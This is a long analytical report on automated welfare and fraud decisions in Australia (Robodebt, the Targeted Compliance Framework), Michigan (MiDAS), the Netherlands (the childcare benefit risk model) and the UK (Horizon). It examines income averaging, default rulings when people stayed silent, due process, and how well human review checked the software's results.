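In early 2017, when newspapers were running many stories about false debts, ministers and officials maintained that the system had not changed. This was partly true, because Australian welfare agencies had averaged incomes for more than 30 years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the older practice as a last resort, used when details of fortnightly pay were still missing after a full investigation. Recipients often agreed that the average reflected what they had earned.

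An average is reasonable evidence of a recipient's income in each fortnight if the recipient confirms that the pay was steady, but otherwise it shows only the total. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore limited its criticism to averaging "as used" in the scheme, which it found was neither accurate nor lawful. The Federal Court had already rejected averaged tax data as sufficient proof of a debt.

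The older practice may also have had faults. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, officers apparently overestimated people's income in few cases and received few if any complaints. But the low number of complaints is weak evidence that the practice was sound, since people who don't know how an agency reached a figure can hardly object to the method.

A method can be in use for a long time and still be unlawful. The agency also used income apportionment, which divided pay between benefit fortnights when a pay period overlapped more than one. *Lessons in lawfulness* (Anderson, 2023), by the current Commonwealth Ombudsman, treats this as separate from Robodebt's averaging, but its use before Parliament changed the law in December 2020 also led to legal problems. The two are easy to confuse because officials sometimes called averaging "apportionment".

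Removing the staff checks also changed whose income the agency averaged. The old manual reviews had covered only the files with the largest discrepancies, which looked most likely to contain an overpayment. Robodebt extended the process to the weaker matches that nobody had pursued. In 2014 the agency counted 866,857 of these from three financial years. The royal commission thought the earlier reviews had probably recovered most of the money, so a larger share of the remaining people presumably owed little or nothing. Even if averaging had worked fairly well on the strongest cases, that would not have justified using it on the rest.

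An officer could also act on something unexpected in a file, such as a letter showing when a job had ended. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the royal commission called the automated rules "extremely rigid" because the software could take only the actions its programmers had defined.

### What the planners knew in 2014

Because of the backlog, the planners wanted to calculate debts from tax data without asking employers to verify it. According to an internal email from November 2014, tax matching had flagged 260,000 people for the latest financial year, but the agency could review only about 30,000.

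That month the agency tested the calculation on matches from 2010–11, and it produced an overpayment in 94% of cases. The agency had selected people because their tax records showed more income than they had reported, and averaging then assigned some of that income to fortnights on benefit. The calculation would probably have produced a debt in most of these cases whether or not the people had been honest, and the truthful person in the worked example would have counted towards the 94%. An official hoping for savings could easily misread the figure as a sign that the matches were good.

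A planning document also recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. Errors for individuals can be much larger than that, because in the overall figure, debts that are too low partly cancel out debts that are too high.

Officials also had more direct warnings. In July 2014 a lawyer at the agency, worried that the debts might be inaccurate, suggested that letters mention a possible debt without giving an amount. A director replied that this "would appear to defeat the purpose". In November a policy adviser at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the law, wrote that some debts would be too high and that the department could not let any of them "reach a tribunal".

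The planners answered that internal review and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. This had some merit, since manual decisions could be wrong too, but an appeal helps only people who realise that something is wrong and can prove it. An officer who phones an employer can catch a mistake before the debt exists.

### Michigan: from a mismatch to a finding of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency also spread earnings over time, but its software, MiDAS, could go further and find that a claimant had committed fraud. It compared claimants' statements to the agency with their employers' reports and flagged any differences. Michigan Public (2015), a radio broadcaster, reported that the agency recorded more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. Better detection would also have raised the number, so the increase alone did not prove that the findings were false.

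The exact process is not public, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. Much of what is known comes from lawyers and court documents. The software sent flagged claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire and applied a logic tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no branches, to the result. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sixth Circuit, 2023), the logic tree led to a fraud finding if a claimant did not return the form or chose certain answers.

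In some cases the agency itself created the mismatch. Employers' wage records often gave a total for three months, while claimants reported their earnings by the week. One claimant started a job on 14 February 2014. Her lawyer told the Metro Times (*Criminalizing the unemployed*) that the computer had divided her earnings for January to March by 13 and spread them over every week of the quarter, including the weeks before she started.

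For example, a claimant who is unemployed for six weeks and then earns $650 a week for seven weeks earns $4,550 in the quarter. Spread evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, that is $350 a week, including the six weeks without work, so the claimant's truthful reports of zero earnings for those weeks look false.

By May 2017, the agency had reversed 6,872 fraud findings in a partly finished review of cases in which staff had played some part. In 72% of these reversals, or about 4,900 cases, it had originally averaged the claimant's wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had by then disallowed this method. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do, so a reversal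 did not always mean that the claimant had reported correctly.

### Why better wage data would not prove fraud

Weekly pay records would have removed the averaging error, but they could not show whether a claimant had knowingly given false information, as fraud requires. A claimant whose report did not match the records may have made a mistake or misunderstood which week to report.

Northern Express reported the case of a Michigan claimant named Martin, who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each paycheck for each week. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, so the figures did not match. The mismatch was hardly evidence of dishonesty, but MiDAS treated her averaging as fraud. The agency itself was averaging pay over thirteen weeks and using the result as evidence against other people.

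Martin had collected about $2,000 in benefits, and the state demanded $9,000. Michigan law at the time imposed a penalty of four times the amount involved, on top of repayment. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* gives the example of a claimant who had received $10,000 and would be billed $50,000 plus interest. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million about a year after MiDAS began. The legislature later cut the penalty to 100% of the amount involved.

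Because the penalty was so large, an unsupported finding of intent cost people much more than the disputed benefit. According to Kohl's account, if the agency had treated a $10,000 discrepancy as an innocent overpayment, it could have recovered at most the $10,000 and any interest. It could add the $40,000 penalty only by claiming that the person had meant to deceive.

Australia's 10% penalty was much smaller but had a similar flaw. Under the law quoted by Victoria Legal Aid (2020), the agency could add it only if the debt arose because the person had failed to provide required income information or had knowingly or recklessly given false information. The royal commission found no evidence that anyone had considered whether this condition was met. Lawyers who later gave internal advice seem to have assumed that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in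 income.

With that assumption, one weak inference supports another. In court submissions for a claimant, Victoria Legal Aid distinguished the government's first assumption, that averaged income equalled actual income in each fortnight, from its second, that the claimant had misreported. Even if the first had been right, the penalty would still have needed separate evidence.

In August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped letting software make fraud findings. A later court settlement ended what lawyers called "income spreading", according to Bridge Michigan, and the agency agreed to get wage records it could tie to a particular week.

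### The Dutch risk model

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority settled the final amount later. The risk model scored applications, and officials examined those with the highest scores. It was trained on applications that officials had already classed as correct or incorrect. Its inputs included applicants' income and whether they were Dutch nationals. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

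The tax authority had a legitimate reason to look at nationality in some cases. A foreign parent's right to the benefit could depend on lawful residence, and nationality helped to establish which residence rules applied. But officials could have settled that question of eligibility by checking the parent's residence status directly. By using nationality in a risk score, the authority treated a Polish mother living lawfully in the Netherlands as more suspicious than a Dutch mother with the same childcare arrangements.

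Biased selection for checks can harm one group more even if every later decision is correct. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch families and 1,000 foreign families, and 10% of each group have made a small error in their paperwork. Officials check 5% of the Dutch families and 20% of the foreign ones. If errors are as common among the families they check as among the rest, they will correctly find errors in 5 Dutch families and 20 foreign ones. Foreign families are then four times as likely to face the consequences.

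The model was also only one route to an investigation. Fraud teams targeted some childminding agencies as a whole and stopped the benefits of parents who used them. Those parents were suspected because of the agency they used, so removing nationality from the model would not have protected them.

### Losing a year's benefit over a small fault

The Dutch system was severe because of a separate rule about what happened once officials found something wrong. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare cost themselves. If they could not show that they had paid their full share, the tax authority could decide they had no right to any benefit for that year and reclaim everything it had advanced.

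Imagine that a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €10,000, and the parents owe the remaining €2,000. They can prove payments of only €11,500, so €500 is missing. A proportional rule would recognise the proven costs and pay the same share of them:

€11,500 × (€10,000 ÷ €12,000) = about €9,583

The parents would repay roughly €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule they had to repay the whole €10,000, even though nobody disputed that the child had attended and that the parents had paid most of their share. A missing signature or an incomplete contract could also mean repaying the full amount.

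Insisting that parents contribute made sense because a family that pays part of the bill has an interest in keeping it down. An agency that offers "free" childcare can inflate the hours and collect the benefit with little resistance from the parents. This justifies asking for proof of payment, but it doesn't explain why a family that has paid €1,500 of its €2,000 share should lose as much as one that has paid nothing.

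The tax authority argued that the law left it no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, agreed. In October 2019 the court ruled instead that the authority could consider the circumstances and reclaim less. Until then, an official could ruin a family over a few hundred euros even when applying the rule correctly to accurate records.

### Checks that would find each fault

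An agency that checks only one part of a decision can miss serious faults elsewhere. The right check depends on where the fault lies:

| Fault | Example | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid inference from data | Annual pay divided equally among fortnights | Recalculate a sample from payslips |
| Legal conclusion the data cannot support | Mismatched wages treated as intentional fraud | Look for evidence of each thing the law requires, including intent |
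| Biased selection | Nationality raises a family's risk score | Compare with a random sample of families, including those the model passed over |
| Harsh rule applied correctly | A €500 gap costs €10,000 | Compare the loss with the size of the fault |

Recalculating debts from payslips would have quickly shown that the A$5,850 debt was false. It would not have cleared Martin, whose weekly figures were wrong, and in the Dutch example it would have confirmed that €500 was missing. An audit of individual Dutch files could also have missed the bias in selection, because it would not have included the families the model did not select.

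The harsh rule is the hardest of these faults to express as an error rate. In 2018, an auditor who checked the Dutch decisions against the accepted reading of the law could have approved nearly all of them. After the court's ruling in 2019, the same decisions would have needed another review, although the families' records had not changed.

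## Notices, silence and who had to prove the case

Courts, like eBay, decide cases by default. A defendant who ignores a lawsuit usually loses, but the court normally requires proof that the papers reached the defendant, and it can reopen the case if there was a good reason for not answering. Benefit agencies in Australia and Michigan used defaults with much weaker safeguards. Their software treated everyone who didn't answer a letter about an overpayment the same way, whether they knew they owed the money or had moved, misunderstood the letter or thrown away their payslips years ago.

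In 2015 the Australian agency tested an early version of Robodebt on about 2,600 people. Only 40% made contact after the first letter, and half of those went ahead with the tax office's figures, according to Glenn (2017), in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*, a report by the then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. (Centrelink is the department's benefits service.) If the agency also used those figures for everyone who stayed silent, they settled about four cases in five:

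60% silent + (40% × 50%) who accepted = 80%

The agency therefore had good reason to expect, before the national launch, that the default would be its main way of deciding cases.

### The Robodebt letter

Until 20 January 2017, the agency's first letter showed the person's pay according to the tax office and gave them 21 days to "confirm" it online. The agency warned that it would otherwise update their record with the tax figures. The letter left out the phone number of the team handling these cases, and didn't mention that people could ask for more time or that using the tax figures might increase the debt. By the end of 2016, the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*.

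The letter went to the person's account on myGov, the government's online portal, or to their last known address. The first cases covered benefits paid from 2010 onwards, so many people had long since stopped claiming. Glenn describes a Ms G, who had opened her myGov account only for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. She learned of her debt a few days before giving birth. Her baby was ill, and by the time she could deal with the debt five weeks later, the agency had passed it to a collection firm. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many other people did not know about their debts because they had left the benefit system, moved house or had no reason to check myGov.

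People who went online could enter their pay for each fortnight, but many didn't realise they could. One person, Ms D, had her payslips and a diary of her hours but could not work out where to enter the figures.

The form also asked whether any "personal factors" had affected the person's ability to declare income correctly. If they answered no, or never answered, the software added the 10% penalty to any debt. People saw this question before they knew they had a debt, so anyone who thought they had reported correctly would naturally answer no. The law exempted people with a reasonable excuse, but the agency's earliest letters did not mention this. The agency later corrected the first letter but still left the exemption out of its reminders and debt notices.

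### Payslips from six years earlier

To replace the tax figures, people needed to know what they had earned each fortnight as far back as 2010. The tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. The welfare agency had told people on its website to keep employment records for six months, and later changed its advice to keeping them indefinitely.

Ms H left her job in November 2010 and then claimed benefits. Her former employer told the tax office that she had worked there all year. The business had since changed hands several times, and she could not get payslips from it. She offered bank statements and asked the agency to contact the employer, but an officer told her this was her responsibility. The agency had already phoned the employer in December 2010 and recorded the date she left.

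Glenn's report includes six cases in which staff later recalculated the debt using better information:

| Person | How the tax figures came to be used | First debt | Debt after reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms H | Did not answer the first letter | A$5,875 | A$0 |
| Ms C | Agreed online with the annual totals | A$4,386 | A$508 |
| Mr S | Confirmed the annual total online | A$3,777 | A$0 |
| Ms G | Did not see the letters in time | A$2,914 | A$610 |
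| Ms D | Could not work out how to enter fortnightly pay | A$2,203 | A$332 |
| Ms B | Letters went to her parents' address | A$1,442 | A$268 |

These people had all complained to the Ombudsman, so their debts were probably less accurate than most. But the cases show that people who replied could end up in much the same position as people who didn't.

### Who had to prove a Robodebt

Before the agency could recover a past payment, it had to be satisfied that the person had not been entitled to it in that fortnight. Joel Townsend, an administrative law specialist at Monash University, told LSJ, a legal magazine, that Robodebt in effect moved the burden of proof to the recipient. The agency's own guidelines had required evidence of a legally recoverable debt.

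Under the older process, an officer could send a legal notice demanding pay records, and a current recipient who ignored it could lose their benefit as a penalty for not answering. The officer still had to find out what the person had earned, usually from the employer. Under Robodebt, the lack of an answer became a reason to accept the averaged income figure.

There is a reasonable argument for asking the recipient first, since people usually know more about their own work than an agency does. Glenn thought it entirely appropriate to ask them to explain a discrepancy. The argument is much weaker six years later, when the recipient has no payslips and only the agency can compel an employer to produce them. No longer using that power was also one of the main ways the scheme was meant to save money, so the agency had a financial reason to leave recipients to find the evidence.

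Glenn nevertheless concluded that the debts were accurate, given the information the agency had when it made each decision. This is a very limited kind of accuracy, since that information was often incomplete. The agency admitted it had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high. The royal commission later found that officials had misled and impeded the Ombudsman's investigation, so the report is more reliable on the letters and individual cases than on the scheme's overall accuracy.

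In early 2017 the agency began sending first letters by registered post, gave people 28 days from receipt to respond and accepted bank statements more readily. The share of debts reduced or cancelled after people made contact fell from about 16% to about 8%, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising*. Better notices may well have helped, but the figure leaves out everyone who did not make contact, and averaging was unlawful however clear the letters were.

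### The MiDAS questionnaire

Michigan's agency gave people less time and made it harder to tell what they had to answer. Its form was titled "Request for Information Relative to Possible Ineligibility or Disqualification". It asked whether the person had intentionally given false information, and then why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers. Judge Alice Batchelder explained what the software did with them in a partial dissent from the Sixth Circuit's 2023 ruling:

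| Response to the second question | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had reported or filed for the claimant | Fraud |
| Not yet paid when reporting, reported net pay, misunderstood the rules, or thought the employer would report | Repayment without a fraud finding |
| "Other" | Case left the automatic process |
| No response within 10 days | Fraud |

The software ignored a "no" to the first question, and none of the listed answers let people say that they had met the conditions for benefits. One answer, "I needed the money", is true of almost anyone who is out of work. A claimant could also be found guilty of fraud for truthfully saying that her daughter had filed the claim for her.

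The agency had to receive the answer within 10 days of the mailing date, so time in the post reduced the time the claimant had to respond. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from people not responding.

Many people had little chance to respond. MiDAS searched back through six years of claims, and the agency put many of its questionnaires in online accounts that people no longer used. It emailed some people to tell them to check their accounts, but the emails did not mention fraud. It sent letters to others at their last known address. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and the agency did not follow up.

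Jason Doss, a Ford worker, had closed his online account after returning to work. He told Bridge Magazine that he learned of the accusation in March 2015, when money was missing from his pay. The agency said he owed $84,000. He believed the claim concerned benefits he had already successfully defended before a judge.

Once MiDAS had found fraud, the agency notified the person in three separate letters and allowed 30 days for an appeal. The letters gave a phone number, but state auditors found that over 90% of calls to it went unanswered. Meanwhile the debt grew. Batchelder calculated what a claimant would owe if MiDAS found, four years later, that $400 of benefits had been fraudulent:

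$400 repaid + $1,600 penalty + $1,232 interest = $3,232

In September 2015 the Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system could not make fraud findings, and that every finding required a full investigation and a chance to rebut the allegations first. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* quotes this warning. By then the agency had switched off automatic fraud findings.

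### The due process test

The US Constitution forbids a state to take someone's property without due process of law. Unemployment benefits, wages and tax refunds all count as property here. To decide how much process a person must get, courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about disability benefits. They weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would help
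- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

In the original case, the Supreme Court held that the government could stop disability payments before holding a full hearing, partly because the recipient had been told the reasons in advance and could answer them in writing. A written procedure can therefore be enough, but only if people know what they are answering.

Writing for the Sixth Circuit in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc*, Clay (2019) applied the test to MiDAS. Clay found the private interest substantial because people stood to lose wages and tax refunds as well as future benefits. In assessing the risk of error, Clay relied on the allegation that 93% of the fraud findings examined had been false. Clay accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in saving money and staff time, but held that it still had to give adequate notice.

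The 93% figure is less certain than it appears in the opinion. Clay attributed it to the state's auditor general, while Bridge Magazine attributed it to an internal agency review, and Batchelder noted that others had since questioned it. The claimants also argued that at least half of the findings were wrong, which would still be a very high risk of error. Clay said little about the value of extra safeguards. An obvious one would have been to name the employer and the weeks in question on the form. This would have cost very little, since MiDAS already needed that information to flag the claim.

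The 2019 court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, and it held that, if they were, officials had violated a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took someone's property. The district court later examined the forms and found them insufficient to inform people that they were accused of fraud.

In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two officials still in the case. Evidence had shown that the four remaining claimants were no longer receiving benefits when MiDAS flagged them, and that the state took their money months or years after the fraud findings. They had the right to appeal in between. The majority found no earlier case that clearly made such a procedure unlawful, so the officials were immune from suits for damages. The court did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

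Batchelder thought the loss occurred when MiDAS issued the finding, which created the debt and disqualified the person from benefits. On that view, the questionnaire was the only process the person got beforehand. This seems closer to what happened to the four women. One found the debt on her credit report while preparing for bankruptcy, and another when she applied for benefits again three years later. They had a formal right to appeal, but the 30-day deadline had passed before they knew there was anything to appeal. The majority answered more narrowly that nobody had linked these two officials to the way the agency delivered its notices.

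### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In Britain, people who could not disprove a computer's figures went to prison. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office expected them to make up any shortfall Horizon showed. The software had no option for disputing a shortfall, so they had to phone a helpline.

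Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Yorkshire, called for help 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and in 2007 the High Court held that, because he had signed the branch accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer at the trial and lost. The court ordered him to pay costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

Until 2000, anyone relying on computer records in an English criminal case had to show that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed that rule after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, criticised it as impractical. The prosecution still has to prove guilt, but English courts now presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The evidence a sub-postmaster needed to rebut that presumption was mostly in Fujitsu's records of known faults.

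Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases involving Horizon. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions. Juries and magistrates, rather than Horizon, decided the contested cases, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty, but nobody outside the Post Office and Fujitsu could easily check Horizon's figures.

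A group of 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the Post Office had to prove that a shortfall was a real loss. In a second judgment he found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust", that its faults had caused shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

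The presumption remained in force after the convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on changing how criminal courts treat evidence produced by software, and the presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April. Going back to the old rule would also have drawbacks, because prosecutors might have to prove the reliability of every routine phone record. A more limited reform would make them disclose known faults and show that the software was reliable whenever its output was central to the case.

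### What silence cost

| System | Time to respond | Result of silence |
|---|---|---|
| eBay, missing item | 3 business days | Seller refunds one purchase |
| Robodebt, 2016 | 21 days | Debt based on averaged pay, plus 10% |
| MiDAS | 10 days, including postage | Fraud finding, repayment, a penalty of four times the benefits, and interest |

eBay's deadline is the shortest, but its default is the easiest to defend. A seller is using the site at the time, the sale is recent and the tracking record is usually easy to find. If the seller misses the message anyway, the loss is limited to roughly the price of the goods. A former claimant in Michigan could miss a message about benefits from six years earlier and owe many times what they had received.

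MiDAS also treated silence as evidence that a person had meant to deceive the agency, although an unopened message does not show what someone intended years before. eBay does not need to make this inference, because it can refund a buyer without deciding that the seller is dishonest.

An agency could instead treat silence as a reason to look further. Glenn recommended that the Australian agency use its legal powers to get pay records when people could not get them and asked for help. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended giving people ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before the agency tried to collect it, and generally suspending collection during a dispute. Neither measure would do much for people who never learned of the debt. To protect them, staff would have to check the employer's records before the agency raised a debt, and both agencies had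 introduced automation to avoid that work.

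## Human staff and internal quality checks

Michigan's unemployment agency left some of its fraud cases to staff. When it later rechecked tens of thousands of findings, it kept separate counts for those an investigator had handled and those the computer had made alone. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much difference the staff made.

### Michigan's reviews of its fraud findings

The agency began rechecking cases under pressure from the US Department of Labor. A state spokesman blamed employers for supplying inaccurate information and said there was "nothing wrong with the system", according to WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*. In December 2016 the agency said it had reviewed 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided automatically and overturned 93% of them, FOX 17 (2016) reported. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false'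 unemployment claims* (2017) puts the number of false findings at 20,965. The 93% in the Sixth Circuit's 2019 opinion therefore seems to come from the agency's own review.

A larger review, finished in August 2017, covered 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The breakdown comes from Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), an announcement by the unemployment agency's parent body:

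| Who decided | Findings | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer flagged the case, then an investigator handled it | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | About 70% |

Some accounts do not make this distinction. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) applied the 85% to all 62,784 cases, which would mean about 53,000 false findings. The agency reversed 43,928, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

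The 40,195 computer decisions probably include the 22,427 from the first review. If so, the agency reversed about 74% of the others, which would explain why the reversal rate fell from 93% to 85%. According to the announcement, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, so a person could still owe money after a reversal.

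It is tempting to conclude that investigators halved the error rate. They may have done much better than that, or hardly anything at all. The review covered only cases that ended in a finding of fraud, so if an investigator looked at a flagged claim and cleared the claimant, the case is missing from the figures. Suppose investigators received the same mix of cases as the computer, and 85 out of every 100 claimants were innocent of fraud. To end up with 44% of their findings wrong, they would have had to clear 73 of the 85:

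12 innocent ÷ (12 innocent + 15 guilty) = 44%

On that assumption, staff caught about six in seven false accusations. But the cases they received may already have been stronger than the automatic ones. Most of the automatic findings involved people who had not responded, whereas the cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). To show which explanation is more accurate, the agency would have to count the claimants its investigators cleared. Either way, investigators failed to stop about 9,900 wrong findings.

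### Why wrong findings got past investigators

Many of the investigators were probably applying the same faulty rules as the computer. By May 2017, most of the reversals in cases with staff involvement were due to averaging wages over a quarter. An investigator who averaged wages this way would have reached the same answer as the computer, however carefully they read the file.

The other reasons the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave are closer to ordinary mistakes. In 15% of the reversals, it managed to reach the claimant and got new information. In 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the original decision and nobody had acted on it. In another 5%, or about 340 cases, there had been no overpayment, so the claimant had obtained nothing by fraud. A second look at the file might have caught those cases.

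"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. In *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how MiDAS recorded each stage of a case, marking it "batch" if the software had completed it automatically. One staff member opened three fraud cases against a claimant, Kristen Mendyk, but the decisions were marked "batch". The software had moved the cases from awaiting a decision to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The agency's witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decisions.

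In another case, a claimant had handwritten their answers on an old form, so an employee had to type them in. That was the employee's only role, and the software closed the case as fraud about four hours later.

Michelle Davison's file shows that employees handled almost every stage of her case. The agency found that she had committed fraud because she did not answer a questionnaire, which she said arrived after she had moved. Lawson noted that staff used the same logic trees as the software. The rule they followed gave them no reason to ask whether she had received the questionnaire. Davison later won an appeal.

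Staff had apparently been more hesitant to find fraud before MiDAS. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm advising the agency, urged it to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because they thought it too harsh on claimants. This reluctance, which CSG treated as a problem, may have protected people from accusations that the evidence did not support.

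CSG proposed that the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. If the examiner disagreed, a manager would have to approve the change. This rule would discourage careless or biased overrides, but it would also make agreeing with the computer easier for an examiner with a long queue, since only disagreements would need justification and approval. If the computer is usually wrong, it would make more sense to require a second person's approval before accusing someone of fraud.

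### Experiments with algorithmic advice

Researchers have tested how people use such recommendations, mostly in criminal justice. In an experiment that Green and Chen published in 2019, participants read the files of defendants awaiting trial, and some also saw an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score made more accurate predictions than those who didn't, but less accurate ones than the algorithm alone, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

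*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead reports that the score did not improve accuracy. *Man and machine* seems more reliable because it is more specific, reporting that false alarms fell for both black and white defendants. Both report that the score could increase racial disparities.

If an algorithm is more accurate than the people checking it, their corrections can make its results worse. In Michigan, however, 85% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, so even a mediocre investigator who was free to disagree would probably have improved the results.

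People do not always follow a machine's advice. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In a separate study, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. These percentages measure different things, and neither shows how much checking people did. People may agree with a recommendation because they reached the same view independently, or reject it because of a prejudice.

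*Man and machine* also describes a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges seem to have used additional information well. This is probably the best reason to have a person check a benefit decision, because an official can phone an employer and ask which weeks someone worked. The experiments tested predictions of what defendants would do, so they may underestimate how well people do when they can look up the answer.

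A British example shows the same advantage on a small scale. A participant interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. When she read the summary, she noticed that it was about something completely different. The participant thought the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan. This is a second-hand account of one obvious error, and a single wrong detail would have been harder to catch.

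Reviewers also need enough time to check each case. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that required human approval turns into rubber-stamping when there are many cases. An agency that automates to save staff time is therefore likely to give reviewers too little time.

Reviewers can also correct only the errors they see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on checking AI in public services, argues that oversight depends partly on reviewers' competence and partly on which outputs reach them. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, officials saw every case before the computer cancelled a payment, but the only question on their screen was about the job seeker's excuse.

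### How the Targeted Compliance Framework missed a change in the law

Job seekers get a demerit when they miss a required task, such as an appointment, without a valid reason. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can manage their tasks, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, they lose one week's payment for the first task they miss and two weeks' payment for the second. After the third, the computer cancels their payment.

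The change from "must" to "may" in April 2022 let officials spare someone a penalty. The government's explanatory notes gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day. Officials never used this discretion, and by July 2024 the computer had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman traced the failure to the drafting of the bill. Policy staff at DEWR, the employment department, believed the new wording would give existing practice a firmer legal basis, so they did not plan to change that practice. They also assumed the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automated, while the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood what the new wording would require. DEWR later said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

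Services Australia, the agency whose officials decided on excuses, came closest to spotting the problem. When DEWR sent it a draft in April 2021, it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". The two sides had met by 27 April, and DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and the Ombudsman found no record of how the agency had satisfied itself. It had asked the right question but accepted an answer about DEWR's intentions, when it needed to know what the bill's wording required.

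The routine quality checks could hardly have found the error afterwards. DEWR tested its software against business rules, the department's instructions for how the system should behave. Services Australia had a program for checking whether legislation supported its decisions, but the agency believed that automatic cancellation was lawful. It also had a team that investigated serious harm to customers, but the team looked for signs of poor administration, and an official who had followed the procedure correctly would not have shown any.

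These checks did find other faults. In July 2023 DEWR's checks uncovered wrongful penalties caused by two software errors that had kept people in the Penalty Zone too long. The errors affected 1,165 people, and IT staff had known about one of them since April 2020. In February 2024 regular checks found another error, caused by the repair, that affected 73 people. DEWR could find these errors because the results conflicted with its own policy, whereas the unlawful cancellations were consistent with that policy.

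### Ten months to stop, and 45 more cancellations

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. The department took almost six weeks to formally ask for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024, almost ten months after the warning, and made no public announcement that day. It did not brief the Ombudsman until November.

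The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only that there might be a problem, but thought DEWR should have acted soon after receiving the draft advice. The 985 unlawful cancellations averaged about 36 a month. At that rate, roughly 350 happened after the lawyers' warning.

Pausing earlier would also have cost little. Four weeks of payment came to about A$1,400–1,700 for many recipients at 2025 rates, so continuing to pay 36 people a month would have cost about A$50,000–60,000. An official who considered their circumstances might properly have stopped some of these payments, but DEWR could have imposed a lawful penalty later. By then, someone who couldn't pay the rent without the payment might already have lost their home.

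On 24 September 2024, DEWR paused cancellations under a separate provision, which covers people who fail to reconnect with their employment service within four weeks. The system still cancelled another 45 people's payments after the pause. DEWR blamed errors in its internal processes and introduced daily manual checks, according to Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025). Staff can find errors of this kind without legal judgment, because the correct number of cancellations during a pause is zero and a daily count is enough to reveal a failure.

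### What Deloitte found

DEWR had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the computer system. Deloitte found no sign that the system had ever allowed anyone to exercise the discretion the law required. Years of quick fixes had left thousands of lines of duplicated or conflicting code, which made any further change risky. Deloitte also found no enforced process for systematically reviewing individual decisions.

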